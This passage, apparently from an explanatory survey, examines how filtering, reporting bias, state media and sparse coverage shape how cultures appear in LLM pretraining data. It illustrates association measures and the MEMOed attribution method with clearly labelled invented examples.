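| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
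| Quality: similar to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five harm filters generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because many of the flagged sentences were about pornographic actors. Origin had no consistent effect. C4's list removed mentions of Westerners at a higher rate than mentions of post-colonial people of the same gender, while Hatebase did the reverse. Westerners accounted for 84 percent of mentions before any filtering, and applying C4's list would change that figure by about a tenth of a percentage point. Some of this imbalance comes from Wikidata, which has more entries for Westerners. The method also does not cover people without a Wikidata entry, who make up most of any culture.

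A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger regional differences. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central Americans, against 46.4 percent for Western Europeans. Because the rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often filtering removes mentions of Central Americans from the web as a whole. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read, including a film review that praised an African-American drag queen character. That suggests the filters delete a lot of text needlessly, although the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

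### Quality classifiers

Quality filters remove far more text than harm filters, and the two remove largely different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, the Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15 percent of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those the harm filters flagged.

Older quality classifiers learn to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, from random web pages, then score every page by its resemblance to the reference. Lucy and colleagues found that these scores depend largely on a page's subject. A classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages placed 38 percent of news correspondents' pages in the top-scoring tenth and 33 percent of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. One trained on Reddit-linked pages alone placed 43 percent of game developers' pages in the top tenth. Pages by people in more prestigious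 occupations scored slightly higher on average, but a country's GDP made no significant difference.

Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols also had uneven effects. One widely used set, named after DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages but 16 percent of counsellors', probably because a jeweller's page is mostly pictures and product names. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for Eastern Asia. Nearly three in ten Eastern Asian sites belonged to a topic labelled "quality, equipment", which scored badly on many filters. A country that appears on the English-language web mainly through its exporters will therefore lose a larger share of its pages than one that appears mainly through its newspapers, regardless of attitudes towards its culture.

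Many newer pipelines score educational value instead. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to imitate the grades. These scores can reward style as well as substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), on German training data, reports that a fair number of low-scoring pages in FineWeb-Edu samples contained useful information but weren't written as lessons. Neither paper compares cultures, but a grandmother's rambling account of how her village prepares a funeral seems likely to score low.

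### How small differences compound

Pages have to pass all of these tests, so modest differences can add up. Consider an invented case with 1,000 English-language pages from Norway and 1,000 from Sri Lanka. Run on its own, a language filter keeps 80 percent of the Norwegian pages and 60 percent of the Sri Lankan ones. A quality filter, also run on its own, keeps 60 and 40 percent. The result of running both depends on how far they reject the same pages:

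| Pages left after both filters | Norway | Sri Lanka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two filters' choices are unrelated | 480 | 240 |
| They reject the same pages as far as possible | 600 | 400 |
| They reject different pages as far as possible | 400 | 0 |

If the filters are unrelated, the retention rates multiply (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), and two gaps of 20 points leave Sri Lanka with half as many pages as Norway. In the worst case, where no page fails both filters, Sri Lanka has none left. Real filters probably overlap somewhat, since a bilingual page full of product names might fail both. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time, so we can't tell from their rates how much a full pipeline removes. Developers do use filters in sequence. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a general quality filter followed by an educational one that kept the top 50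 percent of text in one phase of training and the top 35 percent in the next.

### What filtering gains, and for which languages

Developers filter training text because it improves the models they train. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered text. Removing low-quality documents improved results on question-answering tasks, even though it left less text to learn from, but it also made the models produce more toxic output. Removing toxic documents reduced toxic output but made the models somewhat worse at general tasks, so developers have to trade lower toxicity against better performance.

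The gains extend beyond English, especially when developers adjust the filters to each language. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text selected with different cut-offs for the language detector's confidence. Arabic did best with a cut-off above 0.8 and Swahili with one around 0.3, which already removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled Swahili. An older multilingual corpus, mC4, had applied 0.7 to every language. The team settled on a formula that follows each language's own scores:

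$$\text{cut-off} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \text{standard deviation}\}\}$$

Filtering rules about matters such as word length were adapted to each language, since Chinese words have fewer characters than German ones. Models trained on the resulting corpus beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had built by hand still gave better results. Several of the adapted rules define normal text using each language's Wikipedia, so encyclopaedic prose is still the standard.

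Others have built quality classifiers for particular languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that a model given further training on filtered Romanian text outperformed one given unfiltered FineWeb2 text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic pipeline with quality and educational classifiers. The developers accepted losing a little useful text in an earlier filtering step because it removed much more noise. For languages with too little text to train a classifier, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) shows how to adapt an English one. The adapted classifiers performed as well as native ones without introducing English-centric bias, but their scores shifted for languages outside the training data, so a single cut-off could remove too much text in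 one language and too little in another.

Nearly all these gains are benchmark scores, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't measure bias or diversity. Work on images suggests that this omission could matter. *FineVision* (2025), a paper presenting a training set for models that handle images and text, cites a 2024 experiment in which developers kept only image captions in English. The model's scores rose on Western-centric benchmarks, but its understanding of other cultures got worse.

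## How cultures are described in the text

Two countries can appear on the same number of pages in a corpus but be portrayed very differently, if one appears in recipes, match reports and complaints about public transport, and the other mostly in war news. Auditors compare these portrayals by looking at the words around a culture's name and, where they can, at who wrote the text.

### Why text dwells on the unusual

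People seldom write down what their readers already know. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and the world "reporting bias", and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Grass is typically green, but writers may rarely say so because everyone assumes it. News text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Both examples come from a 2013 study by Gordon and Van Durme, which *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) summarises.

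*The World of an Octopus* tested whether text records obvious facts less reliably by asking people for the usual colours of objects and comparing their answers with the colours found in text. On nearly every metric, the text matched people's answers less well for objects with one usual colour, which are the obvious cases, than for objects that come in several colours.

What counts as obvious depends on the reader, so the Ghanaian cook mentioned earlier has little reason to call jollof Ghanaian. A Danish visitor might explain how Ghanaians greet an uncle but leave out the dentist's waiting room because it looks like the one at home. Visitors write about festivals and food, foreign correspondents tend to arrive for a coup or a flood, and charities describe poverty to raise money. Local and foreign accounts therefore both omit much of ordinary Ghanaian life. Even if every page is accurate, together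 they give the impression that life in Ghana is mostly festivals and emergencies. Outsiders also label what they see, for example by calling a dish "traditional". This habit is called markedness, and a later section covers it in models' output. It is plausible to extend the point about grass to Ghana, but none of these studies compared insiders' and outsiders' accounts of a country.

A model can sometimes recover information that its training text doesn't state. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. But models have much more indirect evidence about the colour of grass than about everyday life in Malawi.

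### Two ways to score a word

Auditors need a score for how closely a word goes with a group's name. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(g, w) = \log_2 \frac{P(g, w)}{P(g)\,P(w)}$$

For a word picked at random from the corpus, $P(w)$ is the probability that it is $w$, $P(g)$ the probability that it lies near the name $g$, and $P(g, w)$ the probability of both. A score of 0 means the word appears near the name as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles that frequency.

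In a hypothetical corpus of a billion words, two invented nationalities, Keldish and Morvanian, each have 100,000 words near their name. "Festival" makes up one in 10,000 words of the corpus, so it would appear near "Keldish" 10 times by chance. The auditor finds it 300 times, 30 times the expected count, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9.

| Word | Whole corpus | Near "Keldish" | Near "Morvanian" | PMI with "Keldish" | Log-odds z-score |
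| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| festival | 100,000 | 300 | 100 | 4.9 | +9.5 |
| war | 300,000 | 150 | 450 | 2.3 | −11.6 |
| school | 400,000 | 40 | 42 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| festivall (typing error) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12.3 | +0.05 |

PMI ranks a typing error as the word most typical of the Keldish. The error occurs only twice in the corpus, so chance predicts 0.0002 occurrences near "Keldish", and a single occurrence there is 5,000 times the expected number.

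The last column uses a method from *Fightin' Words*, a 2008 paper by Monroe and colleagues. It compares two groups directly, using the odds of a word, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. Before taking the ratio of the two groups' odds, the auditor adds some imaginary occurrences, called a prior, to each count:

$$\delta_w = \log \frac{y_1 + \alpha}{n_1 + \alpha_0 - y_1 - \alpha} - \log \frac{y_2 + \alpha}{n_2 + \alpha_0 - y_2 - \alpha}$$

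Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the word's counts near each name, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the total word counts near each name, $\alpha$ is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of $\alpha$ over all words. Some researchers give every word the same small $\alpha$, as in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026). Others set it by the word's frequency in the full corpus, as in *X-Blocks* (2026), which helps when words are rare or the groups differ in size. The table uses the second method, with 10,000 imaginary occurrences divided among words in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so "festival" gets one and "festivall" gets 0.00002.

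The prior stops the score from becoming infinite when a count is zero, but it doesn't fix the ranking. The typing error still has a $\delta$ of 10.8, against 1.1 for "festival". The remedy is to divide by the approximate standard deviation:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1 + \alpha} + \frac{1}{y_2 + \alpha}}}$$

One occurrence against none is very weak evidence, so the typing error's score drops to 0.05, while hundreds of occurrences support the 9.5 for "festival". As a rule of thumb, chance alone seldom produces a score above 2 or below -2. That rule assumes that occurrences are independent, but one long page about a festival can contain the word dozens of times.

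This caution causes problems for cultures with little text. If the auditor had only 1,000 words near each name, with "festival" three times near "Keldish" and once near "Morvanian", the rates would be the same as before, but the z-score would fall to 0.8. A culture with little coverage can therefore look free of stereotypes only because the corpus has too little text to detect them. A real Keldish dish that appears once would also rank at the bottom of the list, along with the typing error.

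### Direct counts of stereotypes

Researchers have counted languages and place names in open corpora much more often than stereotypes, and the stereotype counts that exist mostly concern religions.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) examined six religious terms in a sample of ten billion tokens, using a score called TF-IDF that favours words common in one set of documents but rare elsewhere. "Christian" was by far the most frequent term. For "Christian", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Hindu", the word "dating" scored higher than the religion's own name, probably because many pages advertise dating sites for particular faiths, not because they describe the religions. "Muslim" was also slightly associated with "sex" and "girls". In FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection, the associations were less about dating and intimacy, so filtering can change how a group is portrayed as well as how often it is mentioned.

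An earlier corpus paper, *The Pile* (2021), found that "radical" often appeared near "Muslim". It also scored the emotional tone of the words near each religious term, which was most positive for "Buddhist" and least positive for "Muslim", with "Hindu", "Christian" and "atheist" in between. The paper warns against reading these word associations too literally. For example, "religious" often appears near "atheist" because people use both words when they argue about religion.

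Measures of tone also depend on the method. *The Pile* scored only the most frequent neighbouring words and found weak negativity for most demographic terms. Elazar and colleagues scored whole sentences in several corpora and found most terms neutral or weakly positive. The exception was "black", which had more negative sentences in every corpus, though some of those sentences may have been about black ice or the black market.

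*Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) comes closest to directly testing whether text reflects Indian stereotypes. Researchers paired regional and religious identities with words, such as "Bihari" with "labourer", and asked six Indian annotators whether society widely holds each association as a stereotype. They then counted how often the two words share a sentence in Wikipedia and in IndicCorp-en, a corpus of Indian news and magazine articles. Pairs that more annotators called stereotypes appeared together more often on average. The trend was similar with normalised PMI, so it isn't only due to some names being more common.

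The method partly favoured this result, because the researchers had kept only pairs that already occurred together in IndicCorp-en. But they also tested traits from a 1977 survey of Indian stereotypes, which had not been filtered this way. The five traits that respondents most associated with a group occurred with its name more often than the five they least associated with it, except for religion in IndicCorp-en, where a single very frequent pair reversed the result. Together, these results are decent evidence that English text about India repeats stereotypes that Indians recognise.

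Raw counts are harder to interpret. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) found "Muslim" and "terrorist" together in 646 Wikipedia sentences, "Christian" and "poor" in 979, and "Hindu" and "religious" in 1,310. These are minimum figures, because the search missed other forms of the words. Without knowing how many sentences mention each group, we can't tell whether 646 is more than chance would produce. Some of the sentences may also reject the stereotype. "Dalit" and "untouchable" appear together in 51 sentences, but it would be hard to explain the history of caste without using both words.

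A comparable count for nationalities across a web-sized corpus would show whether the text describes Scots as "thrifty" more often than it does Danes. The tools for such a count already exist.

### Who wrote the text that sounds like a community?

A corpus can also misrepresent people through text that imitates how they speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use (Dodge and colleagues called it African American English). They searched 12 corpora for AAL, sampling the four largest, with the same kind of tweet-trained classifier that Dodge and colleagues used.

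| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
| --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo 2 pretraining mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu served as a baseline because educational pages should contain little everyday speech. Deas and colleagues compare the other shares with US demographics, which is a demanding standard because the corpora include English from around the world and African Americans don't write everything in AAL. But even if a fair share were 1% of documents, the best corpus would have a representation ratio of only 0.18.

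Three native AAL speakers with a background in linguistics or NLP then read 1,054 of the texts from C4, including some that its blocklist had removed. They rated on four-point scales whether a human seemed to have written each text and whether it had features of AAL. For texts with AAL features, they also rated whether the text sounded like the natural writing of an AAL speaker, whether it portrayed AAL or its speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way, and whether a language model should ever generate it. Nobody knew who had actually written the texts, so the findings on authorship are the annotators' impressions.

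The annotators found AAL features in 45 percent of the texts that the classifier had rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be AAL, but in only 23 percent of those it had rated above 90 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares may therefore be less than half of those in the table, although the classifier also misses AAL on pages written mostly in another variety.

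The annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Seven in ten of these seemed machine-written. Others came from forum users exaggerating the features, or from companies, one of which told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. Some of the 51 percent were probably misjudged, because annotators in an earlier study had similar doubts about 21 percent of human-written AAL texts.

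Song lyrics are another source of AAL. About 12 percent of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip hop lyric. Deas and colleagues consider this a low estimate because the search missed respelled words, but a run that short can also match by coincidence. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from them would poorly reflect how people speak it in everyday settings, such as with colleagues at work.

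The annotators judged 28.9 percent of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5 percent likely to reinforce stereotypes. These figures are the study's weakest result, although they are the easiest to quote. The annotators agreed well on whether a text came from a native speaker (Cohen's kappa of 0.62), but kappa was only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02, no better than chance, for stereotypes. The team had deliberately defined these terms loosely to capture personal views, and it could check agreement on only about 14 shared texts per pair of annotators. The percentages show how often one reader objected, and a different reader might well have objected to other texts. Many of the texts judged inappropriate contained thinly disguised swear words.

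Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAL than to White Mainstream English, the variety usually treated as standard. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as the example of good text. The study compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would delete. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural AAL conversation higher than tweets and lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so loosening the filters alone would mostly let in more tweets and lyrics.

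### State media as a country's voice

Governments publish a great deal about their own countries, usually for free and often in several languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of this ends up in pretraining corpora. They matched 1,183 web addresses to outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media on funding, ownership and editorial control. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2, which gave them 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicate pages.

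Li and colleagues divided the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. In English, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In late 2024 independent pages fell several-fold. The researchers attribute this drop to publishers blocking crawlers, a practice that can change which countries' broadcasters a corpus contains.

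One possible objection is that the team applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and State Media Monitor had only just reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as controlled. But with the 2022 ratings the share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent. A bigger qualification is that state media make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all English pages. They matter much more in some smaller languages:

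| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The government that controls a media outlet isn't always the one that rules the speakers of its language. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which has long broadcast in Uyghur, also counts as controlled, so the Uyghur figure may mix American and Chinese output. Hausa's state media pages come almost entirely from independent broadcasters, presumably foreign ones such as the BBC's Hausa service. So text in a language can still be an outsider's account of its speakers. The dataset also underrepresents countries such as India, where state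 media work mainly through radio and television.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. Their English data had 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They used a language model to break the articles into single facts, then sorted the facts into 1,476 topics and compared them using a version of the log-odds measure. More than 1,100 topics contained only facts from Russian outlets. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the facts. The wording also differed, with one Russian outlet writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one writing that Russia annexed it. The imbalance was far smaller in the two countries' own languages, where 236 of 247 topics had facts from both sides. These figures leave out private newspapers and foreign reporting, so they don't show that English web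 text as a whole favors Russia.

Counting by web address also misses state media articles that other sites reprint. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead searched CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, for five-word sequences that overlap with known Chinese state-coordinated texts. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24 percent. The corpora and definitions differ, so the overall rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.2 percent that Li and colleagues found for Chinese, but reprinting probably explains part of the gap. Because of reprinting, many pages that look like separate accounts of Chinese politics repeat the same official wording.

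## How uneven text produces uneven associations in a model

In the table of counts described at the start, a phrase that occurs even once permanently keeps some probability. A neural network stores everything in one set of weights, which each new batch of text adjusts, so later training can erase what it learned from a rare page. Researchers first studied this with trivia questions and made-up facts. More recently, a team linked what a model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures to documents in its pretraining corpus.

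### Why models learn rare facts poorly

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether a model answers a question better when more of its training documents are relevant to the question. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. This measure is rough, since about 60 percent of the 300 such documents they read contained useful information.

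BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when it contained about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the model's lower accuracy on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model on C4 twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run and hardly changed on questions that had few, which both versions mostly got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

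Whether the subject and the answer appear in the same document also matters. Among pairs that shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of the two no longer predicted accuracy. A model could therefore train on millions of pages about Senegal and still learn little about a particular Senegalese dish.

Collecting more web text may not help much, because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. For each of five corpora, Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents they had, and the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). This gives some support for using public corpora as stand-ins for closed ones, at least for trivia.

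Accuracy improved slowly with model size. Extending the trend for BLOOM suggested that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. That estimate assumes 2022 training methods, so it's a poor guide to current models. Giving the model a paragraph containing the answer improved accuracy much more, and accuracy was then highest on the rarest questions.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of OLMo on Dolma while inserting passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each step, the team measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about these invented facts.

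The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank as training moved on to other text. The loss was fast at first and then slowed:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Here $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, and $a$ is the rate of forgetting. Whenever the time since the last exposure doubles, the model loses about the same fraction of the gain.

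A model can therefore build up knowledge of a fact only if the fact reappears in training before the model has lost what it gained from the previous appearance. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows this the "learnability threshold". They hypothesize that a model never learns facts with longer gaps, however long training lasts, and they expect the threshold to vary between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the text.

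If the hypothesis is right, a culture's share of the text matters as well as its number of pages. Suppose training takes 700,000 steps. A dish mentioned in 7,000 documents comes up about every 100 steps, as often as the repeated passages in the experiment, but a dish mentioned in 70 documents comes up only every 10,000 steps. If the developer doubles the corpus with pages about other subjects, the rarer dish comes up only every 20,000 steps, even though the number of pages about it hasn't changed.

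Repeating a passage word for word gave a bigger immediate gain than paraphrasing it, but that gain faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the experiment. A model with seven billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with one billion. Versions already trained on more text did not gain more per exposure than earlier ones.

### Linking a dish to its documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to cultures in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied state media.) Their method, MEMOed, checks whether a corpus links a cultural item to a culture strongly enough to explain why a model wrote it. They used OLMo-7B because the public can search its pretraining corpus, Dolma.

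The team had the model continue prompts from Culture-Gen, which the next section covers, such as "My neighbor is Yemeni. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing, divided equally among "he", "she" and "my neighbor". Another model, Llama 3 70B, extracted 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct garments from the continuations.

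MEMOed then examines the documents that contain both the item and the culture's name, meaning the country or the nationality. It first measures how far a document is about that culture rather than others, using what the team calls the document signal-to-noise ratio:

$$d_{\text{SNR}} = \log_2 \frac{\text{mentions of the culture}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the document mentions the culture as often as all others combined, and a score of −1 means half as often. A document counts as evidence for the link in either of two cases:

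- The score is at least 0, and the item and the culture's name are within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B processes at once.
- The score is between −1 and 0, and the item and the name are at most two sentences apart.

As an example, take an invented dish, sarvik, and the invented Keldish from the previous section.

| Invented document | Mentions of Keldish | Mentions of other cultures | Score | Distance from "sarvik" | Counts? |
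| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe blog | 12 | 3 | 2.0 | 40 tokens | Yes |
| Regional food guide | 6 | 10 | −0.7 | 1 sentence | Yes |
| Another regional guide | 6 | 10 | −0.7 | 5 sentences | No |
| List of the world's restaurants | 2 | 40 | −4.3 | Same sentence | No |

The restaurant list doesn't count even if it calls sarvik "the national dish of the Keldish". A Keldish cook's blog that never names the nationality doesn't count either, so MEMOed, like the name searches described earlier, misses much of what insiders write.

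The next step is the contribution score, which is the share of all documents containing the item that count as evidence for a given culture:

$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents that count for the culture}}{\text{all documents that contain the item}}$$

Suppose 2,000 documents mention sarvik and 600 of them count for the Keldish, which gives a score of 0.30. The model also wrote "sarvik" for 11 other cultures. Of these, the Morvanians have 100 documents, a score of 0.05, and the other ten have 20 each, a score of 0.01.

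Finally, MEMOed tests whether one culture stands out from the others for which the model wrote the item. It does this with a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations. (The team first rescales the contribution scores to add up to 1, but that doesn't affect the z-score.) The 12 scores average 0.0375, with a standard deviation of 0.083, so for the Keldish:

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.0375}{0.083} \approx 3.1$$

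Sarvik's score for the Keldish meets the threshold of 2.6, so the dish counts as memorised for them. Its score for the Morvanians is only 0.15. If the model writes that a Morvanian neighbour eats sarvik, MEMOed classifies the dish as borrowed from the Keldish.

"Memorised" is a strong word here, because MEMOed infers memorisation from the training text and the fact that the model wrote the item. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without their trivia documents, but nobody retrained OLMo without the sarvik documents to see whether it would stop naming the dish.

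### Why six or seven cultures are too few

The final step is flawed when the model writes an item for only a few cultures, because one very high score also raises the average and the standard deviation, which limits its z-score. Among $n$ values, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993, *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*).

The most lopsided case, in which one culture has a score of $h$ and all the others have 0, reaches this limit. The average is $h/n$, so the top score is $h(n-1)/n$ above it. The standard deviation is $h/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the top score's distance from the average by the standard deviation cancels $h$ and leaves $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, so stronger evidence can't raise the result. Some software divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when calculating the standard deviation, which raises the limit to $\sqrt{n-1}$.

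| Cultures compared | Highest possible z-score | With the other standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 2.27 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 2.65 |
| 9 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| 12 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

With six or seven cultures, then, no item can reach a z-score of 2.6 by either formula. Li and colleagues knew that z-scores are unstable in small groups and added a fallback rule, but its formula covers only items written for five cultures or fewer. Under this rule, the culture with the highest contribution score qualifies if that score is above 1/110, or about 0.009.

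This leads to odd results. If the model wrote "sarvik" for five cultures, the dish would count as memorised even if only 20 of the 2,000 documents linked it to the Keldish, as long as no other culture scored higher. It would not count as memorised if the model wrote it for seven cultures, even if all 2,000 documents linked it only to the Keldish.

The test is also harder to pass for items that several cultures share. Under the first formula, a dish that two cultures share equally can reach 2.6 for either of them only if the model writes it for at least 17 cultures. If three cultures share it equally, the minimum is 25. Many foods and garments don't belong to a single country, so this probably affects real items.

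The flaw makes the label unreliable for some items, but it doesn't seem to explain the study's main result. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 2, which an item written for six or seven cultures can just reach. The correlations with frequency, discussed below, rose by less than 0.03.

### Four kinds of association

Memorised items include miso soup for Japan and pho for Vietnam. Li and colleagues checked the labels by asking 257 people, each born in one of eight countries and living in the United States, whether items came from their culture or were emblematic of it. MEMOed's labels matched their judgements fairly well on clothing (an F1 score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect) and less well on food (0.670). Memorised items need not be traditional. In some of the disagreements, MEMOed linked business suits to Japan and Western-style bridal gowns to India.

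Diffuse items, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, are those that the model wrote for at least 55 of the 110 cultures and that have no clear link to any of them. Li and colleagues consider them undesirable because they aren't specific to any culture. But they aren't necessarily wrong, because an English sentence that begins "My neighbor is Yemeni" often describes somebody who has moved abroad and may well be wearing jeans.

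An item is borrowed when the model has memorised it for one culture but writes it for another, which the team calls cross-culture generalisation. The model mistakenly gave South Koreans kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan, but some borrowed items aren't mistakes. MEMOed labels biryani as memorised for India and borrowed for Pakistan, where it is also a common dish. It also links the hijab to Iran alone and treats it as borrowed for Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia.

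To find out why items cross over, the team looked at documents that mention both cultures and the item. Documents mentioning hijabs, Iran and Saudi Arabia were largely about women's rights and politics, while those mentioning kimonos, Japan and South Korea were about fashion and art. Shared subjects could plausibly explain the crossover, but the team studied only four items this way. Some pairings also look accidental, since the keywords for kimonos, Japan and El Salvador included "dell" and "laptop".

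Weakly generalised items are broader descriptions, such as "robe" instead of "kimono" or "long top" instead of "salwar". To find them, Li and colleagues asked a version of OLMo to define each memorised item and looked for other items that shared words with the definition. This is the weakest part of the method, because the model could have learned "robe" from other texts about robes, and shared words don't show that it came from "kimono". In one example, they trace "grilled chicken" to ayam goreng, which is fried. They also counted combinations of diffuse items, such as "black t-shirt", as weakly generalised.

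### Many memorised dishes, few memorised answers

The results look very different depending on whether one counts distinct items or everything the model wrote.

| Kind of association | Distinct foods | Food responses | Distinct garments | Clothing responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised | 46% | 4.1% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Borrowed | counted as memorised | 11% | counted as memorised | 4% |
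| Weakly generalised | about 38% | 5% | about 65% | 3% |

(The published figures for distinct garments add up to slightly more than 100 percent, so a few probably fall into two groups. The remaining foods are mostly typing errors, brand names and things that don't exist.)

The first count gives a dish that the model wrote once the same weight as "chicken", which it wrote many times. If a model answers a question about dinner 100 times, saying "chicken" 90 times and naming ten different national dishes once each, national dishes make up ten of its 11 distinct foods, or 91 percent, but only 10 percent of its answers. For OLMo-7B, the 46 percent figure describes the range of dishes linked to a culture in its text, while the 4.1 percent figure is much closer to what a user would see.

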